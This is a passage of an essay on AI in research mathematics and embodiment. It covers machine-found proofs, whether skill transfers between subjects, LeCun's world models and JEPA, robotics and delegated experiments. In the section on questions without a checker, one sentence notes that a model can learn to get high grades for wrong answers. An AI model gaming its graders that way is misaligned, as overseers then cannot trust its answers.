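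A formal version of a proof can also leave doubt about what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof and the code did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the written proof's.

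Outsiders have checked two later results more thoroughly. On 10 November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). The other half of the official problem, the mass gap, remains open.

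On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, ran it through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. The statement takes only a few lines, so people can check that it correctly expresses the hypothesis even though nobody can read the whole proof.

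On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP, which roughly means that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by human experts.

These results leave little doubt that machines can do research mathematics at the highest level, and that a computer can verify proofs too long for people to read. They don't show that learning mathematics gave the machines any other ability.

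### Does mathematical skill carry over?

Researchers can test this by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring how its other skills change. The experiments described here date from 2024 and 2025 and use much weaker models than those that produced the recent proofs, so their results may not hold for larger ones.

Whether training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities depends heavily on the training method. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce ones that reach the right answer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved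 correspondingly on other tasks. They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved on a range of other tasks, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

A likely reason is that imitation pushes every token of the model's output towards somebody else's way of writing. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own solutions more likely, so it disturbs less of what the model has already learned. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found much larger changes inside the models trained by imitation.

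Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues found a similar difference in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained a model to combine four playing cards into the number 24, with each jack, queen and king counting as 10, then changed the values to 11, 12 and 13. They also trained it to follow written directions through a city using compass points, then switched to "left" and "right". The table gives the model's accuracy under the changed rules, which for the city is the share of individual steps it got right.

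| Task with changed rules | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card arithmetic | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Directions through a city | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Imitation taught the model the old rules so thoroughly that it could no longer follow new ones. But each test used the same kind of task as the training, so the gains from reinforcement learning are evidence that a model can adapt within a task, not that what it learns from mathematics transfers to other kinds of task.

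Transfer between formal subjects has better support. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. Its scores on two mathematics contests rose by 125% and 38% relative to its starting scores. The code-only training in *Absolute Zero* also improved performance in mathematics. Code may even help with ordinary language. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues reported that including code in a model's first stage of training improved its reasoning in natural language by up to 8.2% and its knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, also in relative terms.

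*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues, suggests a limit to how far training on mathematics and code improves ability in other subjects. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those subjects themselves. The researchers link this difference to the models' original training text, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.

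If they are right, training on mathematics mostly helps a model use what it has already learned from other text. It would therefore not help a model trained only on mathematics. Many of these experiments also used the Qwen family of models. A related model improved at mathematics even when its rewards were random, so some of the gains may be specific to that family.

Harmonic's claim about its architecture could be true even if skill in one field never improved skill in another. The same design could work for Olympiad problems, software and engineering, as AlphaZero's did for chess, shogi and Go.

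### Questions that have no checker

Many important questions, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects or whether a treaty will last, have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers. Szegedy's prediction applies to a science only "once" someone has formalised it, and formalising medicine would require observations of patients as well as better logic.

Defenders can reply that much more is checkable than people assume. Engineers already use formal verification on chip designs, and Mehta mentions researchers in France who used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A program can check such software against the rules for benefits because those rules are written down. But it can't check how many children live in a flat, so a claim based on a false address would still go through. Similarly, automatic tests show whether a program meets its specification, but not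 whether the customer specified the right thing.

Another reply is that training doesn't need a perfect checker. People or a second model can grade answers, and the Olympiad proofs in English suggest that models can become very good at proofs without a formal checker. I find this convincing about what companies can build. But it gives up the premise that made the argument attractive, which was that answers could be checked without relying on human judgement. The training signal now comes from people, or from a model that learned to judge from what people have written, and a model can learn to get high grades for wrong answers.

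### Deciding what to prove

A program can generate true statements forever, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, but almost all of them are worthless. Szegedy acknowledged in 2019 that nobody knew how to guide a search automatically towards interesting theorems. What counts as interesting changes over time and often depends on uses nobody has thought of yet. He therefore wanted to direct the machine towards theorems that people had already chosen to publish.

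Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant. In December, outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's computer science proofs also solved a harder problem than the one the model had been given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. The model had done the difficult part, but people recognised its significance. The mathematician Terence Tao goes further in a lecture described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He argues that solving problems was only ever a means to broader ends.

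A machine does, however, seem able to learn judgement about mathematics from text. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself, because they were too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that a human expert at first taught the company's programs taste, and that they later picked it up on their own. Hong has an interest in saying so, and arranging a library that people wrote takes less judgement than deciding what belongs in one. It is much less clear whether a machine could learn this judgement without any human mathematics.

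### How much of the success belongs to symbols?

The AI models that are best at mathematics learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and many of them, including Claude, also accept images. Their success doesn't show what a machine could do with symbols alone. Even Szegedy wanted his system to read pictures of pages, because mathematical writing relies on formulas and diagrams that are hard to represent in plain text.

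Supporters of the symbols-only proposal can make a good case that mathematics doesn't require images. Lean receives only text, the text-only R1 did about as well as o1 in competition mathematics, and blind mathematicians do research without seeing diagrams. A machine could also read Szegedy's pages as typesetting code instead of as images. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that a proof needed sight.

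The role of human writing is harder to dismiss. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He says he found a substitute for the one technique that would not carry over, and that Claude then worked out the crucial details. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures people had created. Supporters could reply that human mathematicians also rely on their predecessors, and that a library of theorems is the sort of symbolic input supporters have in mind. That is fair, but people with senses chose the definitions in the library, perhaps for the kinds of reasons Lakoff and Núñez describe.

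A problem without such groundwork would be a better test. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, says the recent proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a machine found a solution soon, it would be harder to argue that these systems only complete what people have begun.

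## What do systems without a body still do badly, and does it matter?

Models that prove research theorems still can't clear a dinner table. Yann LeCun, who developed much of the network design behind modern computer vision, thinks this gap shows that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He then raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, which builds world models.

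LeCun accepts that language models are good with symbols. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most real-world information is much less predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He argues for perception by comparing data, making a claim about prediction, and pointing to the absence of certain robots.

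### A child's eyes and the internet's text

In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) compares the text used to train a typical language model with the visual signals that reach a child's brain in four years.

| | Language model | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 30 trillion tokens | 2 million optic nerve fibres |
| Data from each | 3 bytes | About 1 byte a second |
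| Time | | 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds |
| Total | 90 trillion bytes | About 115 trillion bytes |

Someone reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read the text, yet the child has received about a quarter more data. LeCun infers that a system trained only on text doesn't get enough information to reach human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes measure how much data arrives, not how much anyone can learn from it. By the same calculation, an hour of staring at a blank ceiling gives a child 7 billion bytes. Much of what a picture contains looks random to a learner, as it did in Finzi and colleagues' experiment. LeCun himself designs his systems to discard most of what a camera records.

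A video model that LeCun helped to build trained on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times a four-year-old's waking life, yet it can't do most of what a four-year-old does. The amount of visual data therefore can't be the main thing that machines lack. LeCun's supporters could reply that a child also chooses where to look and picks things up, but that is an argument that machines need to act, and his calculation counts only the data a child receives.

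Blind children are another difficulty. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun as answering that "for blind children, it's touch". But touch supplies much less data than sight. Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated in 2020 that a young adult has about 230,000 nerve fibres for touch. At LeCun's rate of a byte a second per fibre, these would deliver about 13 trillion bytes in four years, roughly a seventh of his figure for text. Blind children still learn to talk and reason, so this learning doesn't require as much sensory data as sight supplies.

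### Why predicting video is harder than predicting text

LeCun's second argument is about uncertainty rather than quantity. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so after "the ball rolled" it can give "left" and "right" similar probabilities. Nobody could list every possible video frame this way, so early video predictors produced a single frame, and training penalised them for the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one.

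Suppose a pixel will turn out black (0) or white (255) with equal probability, depending on which way the ball rolls. If the network predicts black, its average penalty is 255²/2, or about 32,500. If it predicts a grey of 127.5, the penalty is 127.5², or about 16,300, either way. The network therefore learns to predict grey, which makes the ball look blurred.

More computing power wouldn't fully solve this, because the information is often missing. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of LeCun's keynote at a computer vision conference in September 2026, gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frames depend on whether somebody out of view walks in, and the current frame doesn't contain enough information to tell.

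LeCun concludes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with continuous, noisy data with many dimensions. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that in July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. That is too strong. Newer video generators produce one possible future instead of a blurred average of all of them, and some robot builders now start from such generators. A language model can also write a program to analyse sensor readings that the model couldn't predict itself.

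The weaker claim that predicting every pixel is a poor way to plan actions has better support. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study that attributes a model's success in physical planning to taking the planned action into account and predicting an internal representation instead of pixels.

Even if LeCun is right about tokens, he has shown only how a machine should learn from video, not that it needs video. A machine that received only text would never have the problem, but plenty of continuous data come from things other than cameras. His slides mention a modern jet engine with over 1,000 sensors and an Airbus A380 that reads 25,000 sensors 5,000 times a second, producing 125 million readings a second. A machine that looked after such aircraft would have to learn from these readings, but it wouldn't need human-like senses or a body to do so.

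### How a joint-embedding model learns from video

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts embeddings of the missing parts of a video instead of the missing pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the version that trained on a million hours of video. Its training works as follows:

1. A program cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 pixels by 16 and two frames long, and hides some of them.
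2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' embeddings.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, which gives the target embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the differences between the predictions and the targets.

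The quantity that training reduces is:

Σ |ẑ − z|, summed over every number in the hidden blocks' embeddings

Here ẑ is a predicted number and z is the corresponding target. If a block had only three numbers, with predictions of 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5 and targets of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3.

Because the targets are embeddings, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a ball. But it could also leave out everything and give every clip the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by setting the copy's parameters to a slow-moving average of the encoder's instead of training the copy directly, so the two networks can't converge on one embedding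 for every clip.

The method learned a lot about movement without captions or labels. A small network trained on V-JEPA 2's embeddings identified the action in 77.3% of clips from a standard test, in which people do things like push an object from left to right. On another test, predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, the right answer was among the system's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best system. When Assran and colleagues connected the video model to a language model, the combined system also answered questions about videos very well for its size.

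### From watching to moving

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. The predictor computes the likely next embedding from the current one and a possible action. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions, finds the one that should end closest to the goal, carries out its first action and plans again.

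The system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, but it needed pictures of intermediate goals for longer tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of other early planning experiments with JEPA models "promising yet still limited".

LeCun thinks language models lack this kind of planning. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reports, he said that a system that can't predict the consequences of its actions has a very bad way of choosing them and might be dangerous. It's less clear that language models can't plan this way. The small model trained on Othello moves used an internal board to predict legal moves, although an Othello board is far easier to predict than a kitchen.

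Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They tested these predictors on a real robot arm, using one picture of the goal and no intermediate pictures. For comparison, they tested two controllers from the company Physical Intelligence that follow written instructions. The table shows how often each system succeeded.

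| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of system directly, because they had different goals and training. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" seldom occurs in the robot data used to tune it. RoboJEPA's success generally rose with size, but the scores so far are low for tasks that a toddler can manage. A person also had to position each object by hand to record the goal picture.

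In simulated kitchens, models needed about a hundred times as much training to push an object towards a target as to move the arm to one. They learned to reach a target after about 10²⁰ calculations of training, and to get round an obstacle after about 10²¹. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²², even though any movement in the right direction counted as success.

### Moravec's paradox and the missing robots

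LeCun's third argument is that nobody has built a household robot that can do whatever chore it is given, or a car that can drive itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can clear a table and fill a dishwasher the first time someone asks, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

This is a modern form of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Like Brooks, he attributed this to how long each ability has been evolving. He added that abstract thought seems hard to us only because it is so recent that we haven't yet become good at it.

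A simpler explanation for today's pattern is that companies have much more text than records of movement to train models on. People left trillions of words on the internet for their own purposes, and companies could use them almost for free. There is no similar record of physical skills, such as how hard people grip a wet plate. The 23 public collections that Zholus and colleagues combined contain only 6,692 hours of robots acting, less than half the time LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. If the obstacle is a lack of data, the paradox could weaken as companies record more movement. If Moravec's explanation is right, something about the skills themselves is hard.

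Walking already fits the paradox less well. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a controller for a four-legged robot in a simulator, on randomly generated ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow and rubble without cameras, using only measurements of its own joints and motion. So a robot can learn from calculated physics how to recover when a stone slips, which people rarely write down. However, the simulator relied on measurements of the robot's real motors, and the robot still had to sense its own legs. LeCun accepts that engineers can build a machine with a cat's physical abilities, but he says they can't make it clever enough to work out for itself how to reach the top of a cupboard.

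The comparison with the teenage driver is less fair than it looks, because a 17-year-old has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours seeing and moving before the 20 hours of practice. The system built by Assran and colleagues is a closer comparison, since it trained on general video before its 62 hours of training for the particular task. LeCun also holds cars to the highest standard, Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of several American cities. LeCun says that such cars depend on a lot of hand-built engineering, including explicit models of their surroundings. They also depend on cameras and other sensors, so they don't support the case for a machine without perception.

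Handling objects in an unfamiliar home remains the clearest weakness. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its robot-control model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put away dishes and tidied bedrooms, but the company said they often made mistakes in deciding what to do and in their movements. When 1X started selling a household humanoid that October, it planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Robots do far better in buildings arranged around them, and Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot.

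A success rate that seems decent for one object is poor for a chore that involves many. If a robot placed each object correctly 53% of the time, it would clear ten objects without a mistake about once in 570 attempts. At 95%, it would succeed about 60% of the time. A robot can often try again after a mistake, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

### How much robots owe to text

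Many robot controllers start from a model that learned from text. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists recent designs that start from a vision-language model, a Qwen language model, or a video generator. Its own default design instead learns to predict and act using a frozen video encoder.

Bakshi (2026) explains in *What General Intelligence Requires* that vision-language controllers get real signals about movement from recordings of robots, but their concepts of a cup, "left of" or "gently" still come largely from text and pictures on the web. Bakshi calls this an inversion of human development, because children handle cups before they can talk about them.

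Machines may not have to follow the same order. If a controller can get its concept of a cup from the web and needs robot recordings only to learn its grip, much of what it needs comes from the web. This supports the proposal as far as concepts are concerned. But these controllers learned from pictures as well as text, and they couldn't hold a cup without the recordings.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose early robots avoided obstacles without a map, made a different objection to current robotics in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hoped to teach humanoids to use their hands by training them on videos of people doing chores. Brooks argued that this would fail because the videos don't record touch.

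A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a person picked up a match and lit it, then tried again after an anaesthetic had numbed their fingertips. The person could still see everything and move every muscle, but took about four times as long and fumbled a lot.

Brooks also thought that engineers underestimate how much preparation made earlier successes possible. Before networks learned to recognise speech, decades of work on telephones had established how to record sound and which parts of it matter to a listener. Work on digital cameras did the same for images. Engineers have no comparable tradition for recording touch, so collecting more data won't help much until someone decides what to measure.

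If Brooks is right, LeCun's video models are also missing something, because a film of a hand squeezing a peach barely shows the force. But the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. The experiment shows that touch makes a task much quicker for someone who learned it with touch, but a robot that has never had touch might learn to rely more on sight. RoboJEPA's arm grasped objects 67% of the time using two cameras and the position of its own joints. Neither result is much evidence about reasoning, since people with numb fingers can still do algebra.

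### Learning by moving or by reward

LeCun thinks infants learn mostly by watching. He points out that in their first three months they can hardly grasp anything, yet they are already learning about faces and which things are alive. On this view, a machine needs perception more than it needs a body.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the brain research company Numenta, thinks the brain learns through movement. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the outer part of the human brain contains about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns models of objects by combining what it senses with where it is sensing. A finger on a coffee cup feels an edge, moves down and feels a curve. After enough touches, a column can predict what the finger will feel at each place on the cup. Many columns then identify the object by something like a vote. Hawkins thinks that people reason about politics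 or mathematics in the same way, by moving through an arrangement of ideas instead of places.

Hawkins's theory doesn't require a physical body, because the movement it depends on can be virtual, as when a program follows links from page to page. But the system must be able to choose what to sense next. A text-only model that reads whatever its trainers supply can't do this, though it might if it had a web browser. Hawkins also extends the theory from touch to mathematics, but that part is much more speculative, and systems that learned without any such movement now do research mathematics.

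David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, care even less about what kind of environment a machine learns in. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text will limit machines to roughly what humans already know. They say machines should instead act, observe what happens, and learn from rewards that come from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. A health assistant's reward might combine its user's sleep and heart rate, and a science assistant's might be the measured strength of a new material.

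They support this with a thought experiment. A system trained to imitate people's reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one theory to the next by testing ideas against the world, so a machine that only imitates human reasoning would be stuck with the theories people already have. This argument somewhat underrates reasoning, because a better theory can also come from noticing contradictions in recorded observations, although someone still has to record those observations first.

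Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as an example of the learning from experience they advocate, although its environment is only a proof checker. So in their view, experience can be entirely symbolic in mathematics, but in medicine it would have to include measurements of patients. Their argument supports giving a system data from the world for questions about the world, but it doesn't support giving it human-like senses or a body.

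### Is a body necessary?

The most explicit recent claim that general intelligence requires a body comes from an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. Its two main reasons are that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans.

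These are weak reasons for calling something necessary. Every agreed example of intelligence also breathes and is made of cells, but few people think a machine must breathe or have cells. Fellous and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis, and they define embodiment broadly, to cover any autonomous system, including a simulated one, that receives inputs from an environment and acts on it. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen would qualify, and perhaps even a program that trades on a simulated market. A supporter of the proposal could accept most of this and still build a system without cameras or motors.

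Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind reaches a similar position from studying scientific discovery. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to develop physical intuition before they derive formulas. This is also an argument for a simulator, which a machine could run without sensors.

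Bakshi reviews embodiment as one of 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence, and finds good evidence that human concepts depend on bodily experience. But he writes that the claim that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence". He prefers the more moderate claim that a body provides mental structures which training on language alone can't. Bakshi works at a law firm, and his paper is a conceptual argument, not a systematic review. The moderate claim is also open to doubt, because text-only models do learn some of the structure of colours and places, and nobody has shown which structures they can't learn.

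Surveys of researchers don't settle it either. In one published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents could doubt scaling because models forget what they learn or reason unreliably, without thinking that models need a body.

### Problems on paper

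Even if machines without a body remain clumsy, they may still be able to become superintelligent. In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argued to his colleague LeCun that the ability to solve problems one can work on with paper may be enough.

The recent proofs make this easy to believe for mathematics, and it fits definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks. LeCun instead measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn, so a model that needs 30 trillion tokens scores badly however many theorems it proves. This measure is reasonable, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if the system that found it had learned slowly.

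Outside mathematics, problems on paper usually contain data that somebody collected. A chemist at a desk can choose between two reactions because other people have measured how fast each one runs. A machine could learn a lot from such records, probably much more than people have. When the records don't contain the answer, it would have to get someone to make a new measurement.

### Using other people's hands

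A superintelligence might not need hands of its own to run experiments. Directors of large laboratories rarely touch the equipment, and physicists discovered the Higgs boson by analyzing detector data. A machine could similarly send written instructions to people or automated instruments and read the results as text.

Early systems without a body can already direct laboratory experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, used the results to choose the next experiments, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 can take images, but this kind of work mostly involves sending lists of ingredients and receiving measurements, so a text-only model could presumably do much of it.

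The machine also wouldn't have to explain skills that its helpers already have. It could ask someone to walk across a gravel beach and pick up a stone without knowing how people keep their balance. Its own clumsiness would matter much less, as long as people were willing and able to do what it asked.

Delegation works less well when the problem lies in the physical skill itself. If a surgeon's stitches keep tearing, a machine that reads only the surgeon's description may never learn that the thread felt too tight. A pressure sensor on the needle could detect this, but someone would first have to suspect that pressure mattered and attach one. Delegation is also slow, because the machine could think of experiments far faster than its helpers could run them. It could design robots to work faster, but those robots would need sensors.
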